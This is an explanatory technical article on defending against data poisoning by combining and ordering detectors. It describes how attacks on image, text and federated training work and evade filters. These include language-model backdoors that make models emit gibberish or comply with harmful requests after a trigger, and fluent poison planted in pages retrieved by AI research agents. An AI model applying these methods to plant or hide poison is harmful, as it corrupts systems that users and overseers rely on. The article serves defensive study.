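# Layered Detection Pipelines for Data Poisoning: Choosing and Ordering Detectors

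## Data poisoning, detectors and pipelines

Data poisoning is the corruption of training data, or of the model updates computed from it, to change what a machine learning model learns. It happens before or during training, unlike evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to a finished model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generates signatures for computer worms. There are also cases from outside the laboratory. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

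Most large training sets come from sources that nobody has checked item by item. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean such sets, cites a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection by buying expired domains that the collection still indexed. That percentage would amount to 40,000 images in a collection of 400 million.

Defenders respond with detectors, programs that score items and flag the suspicious ones. An item can be a training example, a document or a model update. Each detector measures one kind of trace and misses attacks that leave a different kind, so defenders often run several detectors in sequence, as a pipeline. Each stage of a pipeline consists of a detector, its threshold and the action that follows from its result.

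### Attack families

An attack family is a group of poisoning attacks that leave the same kind of trace. The trace depends mainly on what the attacker alters. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change only labels, only inputs, or both. The trace also depends on the attacker's aim, which may be untargeted (worse overall performance) or targeted (a wrong answer on inputs the attacker chooses).

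Random label flipping is the simplest case. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) gave random wrong labels to 20% of 8,000 training images of handwritten digits, without changing the images. The accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. This attack leaves a mismatch between an image and its label.

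Label flipping can also target a single class. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars in a set of about 9,600 street sounds. The resulting model misclassified 95.7% of trucks as cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up under 3% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most about three points.

In a dirty-label backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to some training inputs and gives them a false label, so that the model learns to assign that label to inputs containing the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) superimposed a small sticker (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) on training images of stop signs and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. The backdoored sign detectors classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy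 on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a model trained on clean data. The attack also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign bearing a yellow Post-it note. This kind of poison leaves two traces in the training data, the wrong label and the repeated trigger.

A clean-label backdoor keeps the trigger but leaves every label correct. If the attacker only stamps a trigger on pictures of birds labelled "bird", the model can classify them by their bird features and learns little about the trigger. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that this naive version mostly failed even with 25% poisoning. The attack worked when they first made the birds harder for a model to recognise, either by using a generative model to blend them slightly toward another class or by adding small perturbations that raise a separate classifier's error.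 The images still look like birds to a person, so someone checking the labels would find nothing to correct.

Some targeted attacks need no trigger at all. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from a target image t, which the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and an ordinary image b from the class where t should end up. Writing f(x) for the network's internal representation of an image x just before its last layer, they search for the poison image x that minimises

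‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The term with f pulls the poison toward the target in the network's feature space. The term with β keeps the poison looking like b, so an honest labeller gives it b's label. Training then shifts the class boundary to include the poison, and the target tends to end up on the same side. In a dog-versus-fish classification task where only the last layer was retrained, a single poison image succeeded in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy dropped by 0.2% on average. The attack was much harder when every layer was retrained, requiring 50 poison images to reach success rates of up to 60%.

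Untargeted degradation is the oldest aim of data poisoning. NIST describes an attack on spam filters in which the attacker sends spam containing long sequences of words from legitimate email. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks so much legitimate mail that it is of little use. Random label flipping has the same aim but leaves incorrect labels in the training data, whereas the spam in this attack is correctly labeled.

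### Where detection happens

Detectors are most commonly applied to a training set before training begins. In *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the defender holds a corpus of images paired with text and can analyse it with public pretrained models, but does not know whether anyone has poisoned it, how much of it is poisoned or what the attacker wants.

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, each train a shared model on their own data and send the resulting update to a central server. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it back, without receiving the data. A detector therefore examines clients' updates. According to *GShield* (2025), a client's data may contain flipped labels, injected samples or backdoors, and a malicious client can also tamper with the update directly. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum,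 Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a client controls everything on its own device but has access to only a small slice of the total data. It also notes that screening updates one by one conflicts with privacy, because secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that masks each update before it reaches the server, makes such screening impossible.

Attackers can also poison the text used to train language models, both in the original training run (pretraining) and in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a model into an assistant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text containing a few documents in which a trigger phrase precedes gibberish. Models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger when the text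 included 250 such documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The team also fine-tuned an assistant on examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. Defenders may therefore face poison that works even though it is extremely rare in a large corpus.

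Finally, many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which retrieves documents when answering and places them in the model's prompt. An attacker who plants documents in the collection changes the answers without changing what the model has learned, so this is not data poisoning in the strict sense. Researchers still call it poisoning, and filtering the collection is similar to filtering training data.

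### Measuring detectors and attacks

Suppose a defender has 10,000 training examples, 100 of which are poisoned with a backdoor. A detector flags some of the examples, and the defender deletes those and trains a model on the rest. The counts below are invented.

| Measure | What it counts | Counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | poisoned items among all items | 100 of 10,000 | 1% |
| Recall | flagged items among poisoned items | 80 of 100 | 80% |
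| False positive rate | flagged items among clean items | 198 of 9,900 | 2% |
| Clean accuracy | correct answers on ordinary test inputs | 930 of 1,000 | 93% |
| Attack success rate | test inputs with the trigger, from other classes, that the model assigns to the attacker's class | 450 of 500 | 90% |

Recall and false positive rate measure the detector, while clean accuracy and attack success rate measure the final model. Good results on the first pair don't guarantee good results on the second. In the table, the detector catches four in five poisons, but the attack still works nine times in ten because the remaining 20 poisons are enough for it to succeed. Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model has a backdoor. When Khan and Abusaqer stamped a small white square on 5% of their digit images and relabelled them, logistic regression kept its accuracy of 90.1% but assigned 98.6%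 of test digits with the square to the attacker's class.

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so neither figure means much alone. Li and colleagues report that TraceGuard removed 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones, averaged over 19 attack set-ups. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) fix recall at 100% and find that their detector, CASCADE, then flags 5.79% of clean image-caption pairs on average.

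Definitions of attack success vary. Turner and colleagues count only test inputs that do not already belong to the attacker's class, as the table does. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not exclude inputs already in that class. With ten equally common classes, a flawless model with no backdoor would score 0% by the first definition and 10% by the second. For retrieved documents, *GuardRAG* (2026) measures the share of questions whose answer contains the attacker's chosen falsehood. It calls recall the "poisoned document filtering rate" and the false positive rate the "clean filtering rate".

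All of these figures also depend on the attacker. An adaptive attacker knows the detectors and designs the poison to evade them. A detector that does well on standard attacks may do much worse against adaptive ones, and Li and colleagues found such failures in their own method.

### Fixed and dataset-level detectors

A fixed detector classifies an item the same way whatever other items are present. Turner and colleagues built one to show how conspicuous ordinary backdoors are. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then measured its loss (how badly its prediction fits the given label) on each of 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned with false labels. An image's loss does not depend on the rest of the 50,000. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss. A filter with its threshold set at that point would have a recall of about 20% and a false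 positive rate of about 0.6%.

A dataset-level detector compares items with one another, so removing some items can change its results for the rest. One of TraceGuard's six features is the share of the corpus that contains a given phrase, since a backdoor often repeats its target text. If a phrase occurs in 200 of 10,000 captions (2%) and an earlier stage deletes 150 of those captions, the phrase is left in 50 of 9,850 (0.5%), and the remaining poison looks much more ordinary. Other features compare each example with its nearest neighbours, which deletions can also change.

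A detector is dataset-level if its verdict on an example depends on the rest of the dataset, even when its score for that example does not. CASCADE uses pretrained networks to score how far each caption departs from its image, so each pair's score is independent of the other pairs. But the defender then fits a statistical model to the scores of the whole dataset to decide which are low enough to be safe, and treats a set number of the highest as poisoned. Both cut-offs move when the dataset changes, which makes CASCADE a dataset-level detector. The loss check would also become dataset-level if the defender kept the same classifier but always flagged the 300 images with the highest loss, rather than every image above a set loss.

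### Stages and verdicts

A stage can remove an item, clear it as clean, or pass it to the next stage. The first stage of CASCADE, for example, sets aside the pairs with the worst scores as poisoned, accepts those that are very likely clean, and passes the undecided pairs to a second stage, which compares their captions with the captions already set aside.

A made-up pipeline for the same 10,000 examples starts with a loss check that needs little compute, then compares neighbours, and ends with people inspecting what is left. The figures in parentheses show how many items in each group are poisoned.

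| Stage | Examined | Removed | Cleared | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss check | 10,000 (100) | 120 (50) | 8,000 (10) | 1,880 (40) |
| Neighbour comparison | 1,880 (40) | 200 (25) | 1,480 (5) | 200 (10) |
| Human inspection | 200 (10) | 15 (8) | 185 (2) | none |

The pipeline as a whole has a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 2.5%, and people inspect 200 items instead of 10,000. Early clearing and escalation make this reduction possible. Early clearing means accepting an item as clean after a stage that takes few resources, and escalation means sending only suspicious or uncertain items to a stage that takes more. Engineers have long used the same arrangement to find faces in photographs. The drawback is that no later stage examines the items cleared early, and the loss check (top row) cleared ten poisoned items, more than half of all those missed.

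The alternative is the union rule, under which the defender removes an item if any stage flags it, so no stage can clear an item early. In the example, the loss check would remove the 120 items it flags and send the other 9,880 to the neighbour comparison. An item's pass probability at a stage is the chance that it leaves unflagged and goes on to the next stage. Under this rule, the loss check's pass probability is 50% for a poisoned item and 99.3% for a clean one. If all the detectors are fixed, adding a stage can only add to the set of removed items, so neither recall nor the false positive rate can fall.

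Defences for retrieved documents already have this layered form. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) checks documents when they enter the collection, when the system retrieves them and when the model uses them, so a poisoned document has to get past all three checks. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) puts three layers between retrieval and the model: clustering, a filter for the typical structure of planted passages, and a consistency check by a language model. Against an attacker who rephrased passages to evade the structural filter, the consistency check cut attack success from 32% to 15% on one set of questions. It also added about 16 to 19 seconds to each query, a delay few operators would accept for every question if a faster stage could handle most of them.

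## Why one detector misses some kinds of attack

A detector can't separate poisoned items from clean ones if both have the same distribution of scores. Any threshold then flags the same share of each, so recall equals the false positive rate. Which attacks a detector misses in this way depends on what it measures.

### Disagreement with neighbours' labels

A wrong label usually differs from the labels of similar examples. To find such labels, a defender passes every example through an encoder, a pretrained network that maps similar examples to nearby vectors (lists of numbers). The defender then finds each example's k nearest neighbours, perhaps ten, and computes the share whose label differs from its own. A handwritten 7 labelled "2" will lie mostly among 7s, so this share will be close to 1.

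The nearest-neighbour check easily detects random label flipping. Even with 20% of labels wrong, as in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, about eight of a flipped digit's ten nearest neighbours still have correct labels. The check also detects a dirty-label backdoor if the trigger barely changes the image's vector, because a stop sign with a small sticker still lies among other stop signs. But a conspicuous trigger can defeat the check. If it pulls 50 poisoned images into a tight group, each image's ten nearest neighbours are also poisoned and have the same false label, so the check finds no disagreement.

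Clean-label poison has correct labels, so its neighbours usually have the same label. The attack of Shafahi and colleagues is a partial exception because it moves the poison next to the target image in one network's feature space, where the surrounding images have the target's true label. A defender who uses that network should find that the poison's label differs from its neighbours' labels, but may find no difference with an unrelated encoder.

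For images with captions instead of class labels, Li and colleagues measure something similar, which they call Neighbor Support:

S(i) = (1/k) Σ ⟨e(yᵢ), e(yⱼ)⟩

The sum runs over the k examples j whose images are most similar to image i, e(y) is the vector of caption y, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the cosine similarity of two vectors. A low value means the caption is unlike the captions of similar images. In tests on five attacks that keep each image-caption pair plausible, with a threshold that flagged 5% of clean examples, this check found none of the poison from three attacks, and 17% and 35% from the other two. The reverse check, which compares the images of examples with similar captions, found 80% of the poison from an attack called MP-Nav and at most 8% from the other four. MP-Nav picks its poisoned examples from one visual neighbourhood, which probably explains the difference.

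### Separation in feature space

Two older methods look for poison inside a network that has already trained on the suspect data. Both take the activations (the numbers that a layer outputs) of the last hidden layer and treat each class separately. Activation clustering splits a class's activations into two clusters and removes the smaller one if the split is clear. Spectral signatures finds the direction v along which the activations vary most and scores example i by how far it lies from the class average h̄ in that direction:

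score(i) = ⟨hᵢ − h̄, v⟩²

*Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui et al., 2025) tested this method by removing the highest-scoring 15% of each class. Both methods are dataset-level detectors, because the clusters and the direction v depend on which examples are in the class.

Clustering detectors suit the most familiar backdoor, called all-to-one, in which every poisoned image gets the same false label. If stop signs with stickers are labelled "speed limit", that class contains both them and real speed-limit signs, and the two groups often form separate clusters. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested activation clustering on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with 10% of the images poisoned. In five of eight all-to-one attacks, it caught more than 99% of the poison and removed almost no clean images. It caught 90% in a sixth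 and nothing in the other two. One of those two was the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, in which the triggered images belong to the class they are labelled as, so the class may not split. The other was Blend, which mixes a pattern into the whole image and changes the label, so dirty-label backdoors can also escape completely.

The results were much worse for two variants that change only how the attacker assigns labels. In an all-to-all backdoor, a triggered image from class i gets the label of class i + 1. In an untargeted backdoor, it gets a random label, and the model learns to misclassify triggered inputs without favouring any class. Across 14 such attacks, activation clustering removed at most 0.66% of the poisoned images and about 10% of the clean ones each time, so deleting the same number of images at random would have caught more poison.

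Hou and colleagues attribute this to most existing methods assuming that a backdoor is easier to learn than the real task. That assumption holds for an all-to-one backdoor, where the trigger alone determines the answer, but in an all-to-all backdoor the network still has to recognise what the picture shows before it can shift the label by one. A visualisation of the image regions behind each prediction supports this. The regions concentrated on the trigger in the all-to-one sticker attack but spread over the rest of the image in the all-to-all and untargeted attacks. The four other detectors in the comparison also did badly on these attacks, catching at most 35% of the poison in any all-to-all attack and 17% in any untargeted one, though most of them caught nearly everything in most of the all-to-one attacks.

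In the all-to-all version of BadNets, poisoned and clean images separated visibly in the middle layers and then mixed again in the deeper ones, so activation clustering can miss the attack because it examines only the last layer. FLARE instead collects information from every hidden layer. It takes the most abnormal value from each feature map (one channel of a layer's output) and joins these values into one vector per image. Before clustering, it drops some of the last layers, because there the clean images form separate clusters by class. It then compresses the vectors and splits the dataset into two clusters. It labels as poison the cluster that stays together over the wider range of densities, because images with a shared trigger should form a compact group. On CIFAR-10, its recall was at least 98% for all-to-one attacks, 96% for all-to-all and 80% for untargeted, and it never removed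 more than 0.3% of the clean images.

### How quickly the model learns an example

Some detectors track each example's loss during training. Anti-Backdoor Learning, for instance, flags examples whose loss is already low after a few epochs (passes through the training data). This works if the trigger is a shortcut that the network learns first. Other methods rely on the opposite assumption, that poisoned examples are harder to learn because they conflict with the image's natural features.

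A model may learn poisoned images faster or more slowly than clean ones, depending on the attack. Hou and colleagues found that in the first ten epochs of training, the success rate of all-to-one attacks quickly approached 100%, while that of all-to-all attacks stayed below the model's accuracy on clean images and that of untargeted attacks was close to zero. A filter for quickly learned examples would have missed most of the poison from the all-to-all and untargeted attacks. Alex and colleagues tested seven other backdoors and found that some were learned faster than clean images and some more slowly. Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger, had a higher loss than clean data until epoch 10 and a lower one afterwards. The poison rate also matters. A backdoor that blends random noise into images was hard to learn at low rates and easy at high ones.

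Their own detector, BaDLoss, makes no assumption about the direction. The defender adds 250 trusted clean images to the training set, trains for 30% of the usual number of epochs, and records the loss of each example after every epoch. This gives each example i a trajectory sᵢ, a vector with one loss per epoch. The score is

score(i) = Σ ln(‖sᵢ − g‖ + ε)

where g runs over the 50 trusted trajectories closest to sᵢ and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The defender removes the 40% of examples with the highest scores and retrains from scratch. Poison that the model learns at the same speed as clean data would still pass, and the designers acknowledge that an attacker could choose the trigger and the poison rate with this in mind.

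BaDLoss is designed for datasets that contain several attacks at once, which seems likely for data from the open internet. In its tests, CIFAR-10 contained seven backdoors, a set of German road signs contained six of them, and Imagenette, a small set of photographs, contained five, with 8% to 10% of each dataset poisoned. The models learned all the backdoors, and clean accuracy fell by less than 1%. One attack, which changes a single pixel, had failed on the road signs when used alone but succeeded more than 90% of the time alongside the others.

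Of the eight existing defences tested against several simultaneous attacks, only Causal Backdoor Defense kept attack success low, and it severely damaged clean accuracy. Spectral signatures was the best of the rest on CIFAR-10, but three attacks still bypassed it completely. Other attacks can hide the signal a detector relies on. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every image to a given class, and flags the class if its pattern is much smaller than the median. If attackers have targeted enough classes, the median becomes small too and no class stands out.

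BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate to 8% on CIFAR-10, 10% on the road signs and 19% on Imagenette, while the other defences averaged 63%, 75% and 42%. Its advantage was less consistent when there was only one attack. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 4% with BaDLoss, 81% with Anti-Backdoor Learning and 79% with no defence. But on the road signs, it was 33% with BaDLoss, compared with 10% with Neural Cleanse. Removing 40% of the data lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 85%.

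### Perplexity of text

For text, a common signal is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a passage. For a passage of n tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gives to token wₜ after reading the tokens before it. Ordinary prose has low perplexity and garbled text has high perplexity, so the filter discards passages above a threshold. It should do well against documents like those of Souly and colleagues, in which gibberish follows the trigger, and against strings of tokens that an attacker has optimised by computer without regard to grammar.

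A perplexity filter discards text that a language model predicts poorly, so it misses poison written in fluent prose. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) added short promotional texts to web pages that AI research assistants often retrieve, such as Reddit threads, in a simulation that left the real pages unchanged. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 300 poisoned search-result snippets and 300 clean ones of similar length. The poisoned snippets scored lower on average, 3.29 against 3.51, because the planted sentences were more fluent than typical Reddit comments. A perplexity filter would therefore tend to remove genuine comments and keep the poison.

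Reversing the filter so that it flags the most fluent snippets would not help much. The reversed filter rated a random poisoned snippet more suspicious than a random clean one with probability 0.675, where guessing gives 0.5. Two related measures did worse, including Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models. This poison was in retrieved pages, not training data, but the filter would have the same difficulty with any poison that reads better than the text around it.

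Experiments on fine-tuning data give similar evidence. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the worked reasoning in a set of 1,000 questions and answers but left the questions and correct final answers unchanged. Ten altered examples about organic chemistry were enough to make a model recommend an invented textbook in 79% of its answers to requests for chemistry resources. A perplexity threshold that removed 15% of the altered examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, slightly worse than deleting examples at random. The researchers also asked the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the consistency of each piece of reasoning from 1 to 10. This check caught 4% of the poisoned examples at a 2% false positive rate. It did better against a cruder version of the attack that attached the planted reasoning to the original without blending the two.

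An attacker can also leave the text unchanged and alter only the labels. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a topic as the trigger. They took tweets that already mentioned AI and changed their sentiment labels to "negative", which left the tweets' perplexity the same. A label check might detect the change, because the correct label for these tweets was not negative. Across all the tasks and models in the study, which also included other kinds of trigger, the attacks succeeded at least 82% of the time.

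### Similarity of image and caption

The usual check for image-caption data uses CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The CLIPScore filter computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors and removes the lowest-scoring pairs. Like a neighbour check, it can find a false label, but it needs no other examples because it compares the caption directly with the image.

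The filter works when the attacker pairs an image with a caption for something else, but it fails when each caption fits its image. Shadowcast, for example, uses individually plausible pairs to teach a model to describe one concept as another. Li and colleagues argue that every filter that judges pairs one at a time has this weakness. A backdoor depends on the combined effect of many examples during training, and an attacker can keep that effect while making each pair look normal.

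### Four filters on nineteen attacks

The best evidence of how much these blind spots matter is a comparison that Li and colleagues published in September 2026 alongside their own filter, TraceGuard. It covers 19 attack set-ups: eight on models that match images with text, nine on models that generate text from images, and two adapted from image-only training by adding class names as captions. Attack settings and poison rates followed the original papers or their official code. Most of the ten rival defences act during or after training and do not pick out examples to remove, so only three could be compared on recall. These were CLIPScore; Versatile Data Cleanser (VDC), which uses a vision-language model to look for contradictions between an image and its text; and Detect-CLIP, which looks for examples in unusually sparse or dense regions of feature space.

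The table shows six of the attacks and the average of all 19. Each cell gives recall and then the false positive rate, in percent.

| Attack | CLIPScore | VDC | Detect-CLIP | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Poisoning | 100.0 / 4.8 | 32.0 / 31.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 4.8 |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3 / 4.9 | 89.7 / 31.0 | 6.3 / 4.9 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1 / 4.8 | 74.7 / 65.5 | 4.0 / 4.7 | 100.0 / 5.3 |
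| Shadowcast | 0.0 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 23.4 | 50.0 / 5.0 | 100.0 / 7.4 |
| MP-Nav | 0.0 / 5.1 | 0.0 / 23.4 | 10.0 / 2.7 | 100.0 / 4.5 |
| BadMLLM | 6.5 / 4.4 | 11.6 / 7.8 | 0.6 / 3.0 | 99.5 / 16.2 |
| Average of 19 | 36.5 / 4.6 | 46.9 / 23.0 | 7.4 / 3.8 | 98.4 / 5.4 |

A detector's average recall can hide large differences between attacks. CLIPScore's average recall was 36.5%, but it caught more than 93% of the poison in six attacks and less than 27% in the other 13. VDC had the highest average recall of these three detectors, but it discarded nearly a quarter of the clean data, and in five attacks it removed a larger share of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones. Detect-CLIP had by far the lowest average recall, yet it found half of the Shadowcast poison, while VDC found 14% and CLIPScore found none.

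The figures for a single attack also need caution. In the main comparison, CLIPScore caught 98% of the poison from the BadCLIP attack, but in a separate experiment by the same team, CLIP similarity caught only 2% at a false positive rate of 5%. Small differences in how an attacker constructs the examples may determine whether CLIP similarity works. The team that ran the main comparison also designed the winning filter, though it ran the competing detectors with official code or published settings.

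### Six features in parallel

TraceGuard starts from the observation that a small poison set succeeds only if its examples push the model in the same direction during training. Examples that do so tend to have something in common, which may be visible in the dataset before any training. It looks for this with six features:

- Neighbor Support from images to captions, and the same from captions to images (two features)
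- Neighbor Disagreement, which asks whether going from an example to its image neighbours and then to their caption neighbours leads to the same places as going in the opposite order
- Image-Text Support Gap, which is large when an example is close to its neighbours in one medium but not in the other
- Text-Span Frequency, the share of the dataset that contains the example's most common phrase
- Text-Span Erasure Gain, the increase in Neighbor Support after deleting the phrase that causes the most mismatch

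Each detection feature misses some kinds of attack. At a false positive rate of 5%, Neighbor Disagreement found 90% of Shadowcast's poison but only 9% of the Text-Guided Backdoor's, which relies on a trigger word. Text-Span Frequency found all of the Text-Guided Backdoor's poison but only 2% of Shadowcast's. No single feature found more than 28% of BadCLIP's poison.

TraceGuard uses the features to rank the dataset in five ways and counts how many rankings place each example in their top 10%. This count runs from 0 to 5 and averages 0.5. The filter then takes the ranking that agrees best with the others and cuts it at a fraction p. For several values of p between 1% and 70%, it computes the contrast c, which is the average count above the cut minus the average below it. It chooses the p with the largest value of p(c − 2), provided that c is at least 1. Suppose the top 5% has an average count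 of 4, so the rest averages about 0.3. Then c is about 3.7 and p(c − 2) is about 0.08. If the top 10% averages 2.5, c is about 2.2 and p(c − 2) is about 0.02, so the filter cuts at 5%.

It then checks whether the suspicious examples share a rare phrase, or whether a few of them have far more extreme feature values than the rest. If so, it may replace the first selection with the group it found. On MP-Nav, this step raised recall from 5% to 100% and lowered the false positive rate from 20% to 4%. Changing the threshold on a single ranking could not have achieved this.

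This design is the main alternative to running detectors in sequence. The defender must compute all six features for every example, but no feature loses information because an earlier stage has deleted examples. How the features are combined also matters, because averaging their rankings lets five unremarkable scores outweigh the one that exposes the attack. When Li and colleagues averaged the six rankings and removed the same number of examples, five attacks still had success rates between 24% and 100%, compared with at most 3.2% for the full method.

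### Could one detector be general?

One objection to layering is that these blind spots may belong to particular detectors, and a good enough detector would have none. TraceGuard's results strongly support this view. Its recall was at least 90% on all 19 attacks, with the same settings throughout and no information about the attack or the poison rate. It should also generalise, because an attacker who removes every common influence on training also removes the attack. When Li and colleagues strengthened five attacks without adding poisoned examples, the poison moved further from the clean data on the features that exposed it.

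However, much of this generality comes from combining signals. In the first selection step, TraceGuard caught 58% of the BadCLIP++ poison with all six features but only 18% without the two Neighbor Support features. For the Text-Guided Backdoor, dropping Neighbor Support made no real difference, but dropping the two phrase features cut recall from 26% to 7%. FLARE likewise gets its breadth from using every layer, and BaDLoss from using the whole loss trajectory. These results seem to favor using several signals, whether inside one program or in several stages.

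The high recall also depends on the choice of encoder. The main results use one version of CLIP, and the team repeated the detection tests with four other encoders, with all other settings fixed. Averaging the reported figures over the 19 attacks gives a recall of 72%, 67%, 63% and 28% for these encoders, the last of which is below CLIPScore's average, against 98% for the original. On MP-Nav, the detector found no poison with three of the four encoders, and with the fourth it found all of it but discarded 53% of the clean data. Adjusting the settings for each encoder might recover some of the lost recall, but a defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to do so.

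A detector can catch most of the poison and still not stop the attack. TraceGuard caught 91% of the poison from the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack succeeded as often as before. In a separate control, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time when only the poison TraceGuard had detected was removed, compared with under 2% when all of it was removed. Li and colleagues report further failures when poison is rare, when several attacks share a dataset, when the attacker knows the filter, and when the dataset contains no poison.

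None of these general detectors has been shown to cover every family of attack. TraceGuard was tested on targeted attacks and backdoors on image-text data, and FLARE was tested only on backdoors on images. Neither was tested on random label flipping or the untargeted spam attack that NIST describes. FLARE looks for a compact group of examples that share a trigger, and examples with randomly flipped labels have no trigger.

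More tests would narrow this gap but couldn't close it. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) points out that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so success against known attacks cannot establish that a defence will withstand a new one. The paper instead analyses all possible attacks against a given defence. For an idealised defence on two image datasets, it shows that adding 30% poisoned data could not push a simple classifier's test error above 4%. This is much stronger assurance than a table of recalls, but it concerns overall error, which a successful backdoor leaves almost unchanged.

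## How stages are chosen to cover different attacks

A pipeline designer starts with a list of attack families and finds out which detectors catch each one. The pipeline should include at least one detector that catches each family. A further stage is worth adding only if it catches attacks the others miss, because each stage takes time and flags some clean items.

### Coverage tables

A coverage table has a row for each attack family and a column for each detector. The recalls below are invented, but they roughly follow published results for labelled images. In this example, each detector flags 2% of clean images.

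| Attack family | Neighbours' labels | Activation clustering (last layer) | Loss trajectories | Clustering on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flipping | 95% | 10% | 70% | 5% |
| All-to-one backdoor | 50% | 98% | 78% | 97% |
| All-to-all backdoor | 75% | 1% | 60% | 95% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 2% | 5% | 72% | 85% |

Suppose the designer wants a recall of at least 80% for every attack family. Clustering on all layers achieves this for three of the four, so the designer chooses it first. It finds almost no randomly flipped labels, so the designer adds the neighbour check, which finds 95% of them. Together, the two stages meet the target for all four families. Activation clustering has the highest recall in the table, 98%, but for an attack that clustering on all layers already catches. Loss trajectories have a higher average recall than the neighbour check, 70% compared with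 56%, but adding them wouldn't bring any more families up to the target.

Average recall is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector is worth adding, as Detect-CLIP's relative success against Shadowcast also showed.

The table also doesn't show how much two detectors overlap. On the all-to-all backdoor, the neighbour check finds 75% of the poison and loss trajectories find 60%. Together they could find between 75% and 100%, depending on how many poisoned images both flag. The designer has to run them together to measure the overlap.

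The rows should reflect the traces that attacks leave. *Characterizing Detectability in 3DGS Poisoning* (2026) studies these traces for 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from photographs. It covers four attack families and four places to look for them: the photographs, the camera positions and points computed from them, the model's behaviour during training, and the finished model. The evidence is often somewhere other than where the attacker intervened, so a defender who inspects only the photographs because the attacker altered them may miss it.

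Dahme's coverage table for the street-sound classifier shows which controls detect label flipping and which detect backdoors. Monitoring overall accuracy detects neither. Checking accuracy class by class detects label flipping but not backdoors, while looking for anomalies in the distribution of features detects backdoors but only some label flipping. A defender could combine these two checks to cover both attacks. Dahme writes that no single control detects both, but the table lists two that do: cryptographic signatures on the files at each step of the pipeline, and hashes (digital fingerprints) of the spectrograms, the images of sound on which the model trains. However, both reveal only changes made after they were created, so they would miss poison already in the data.

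An empty cell may also mean that nobody has tested that defence against that attack. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning in federated learning, notes that researchers often evaluate defences against poisoned data separately from defences against tampered model updates. A defender who faces both attacks then has results for each defence against only one of them.

### How MESAS filters client updates

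*Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023) applies similar reasoning within a single defence for federated learning, MESAS (short for Metric-Cascades). MESAS runs on the server and examines each client's model before the server combines them. It computes six metrics, chosen so that a poisoned model that looks normal on one is likely to look abnormal on another. In the table, G is the shared model the server sends out and L is the model a client sends back.

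| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| EUCL | the Euclidean distance between L and G |
| COS | the cosine distance between L and G, which depends on the angle between them |
| COUNT | the number of parameters that are larger in L than in G |
| VAR | the variance of the parameters of L |
| MIN | the smallest non-zero change in any parameter |
| MAX | the largest change in any parameter |

COUNT can often distinguish two models that lie at the same angle from G but in different directions, which COS cannot do. VAR detects a poisoned model whose parameters are more spread out than those of the honest models, even if it matches them in distance, angle and count. A few extreme parameters barely affect the variance of a network with millions of parameters, so MESAS uses MIN and MAX to find them. It computes each metric for the whole model and for each layer, because an attacker may confine the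 poison to one part of the network.

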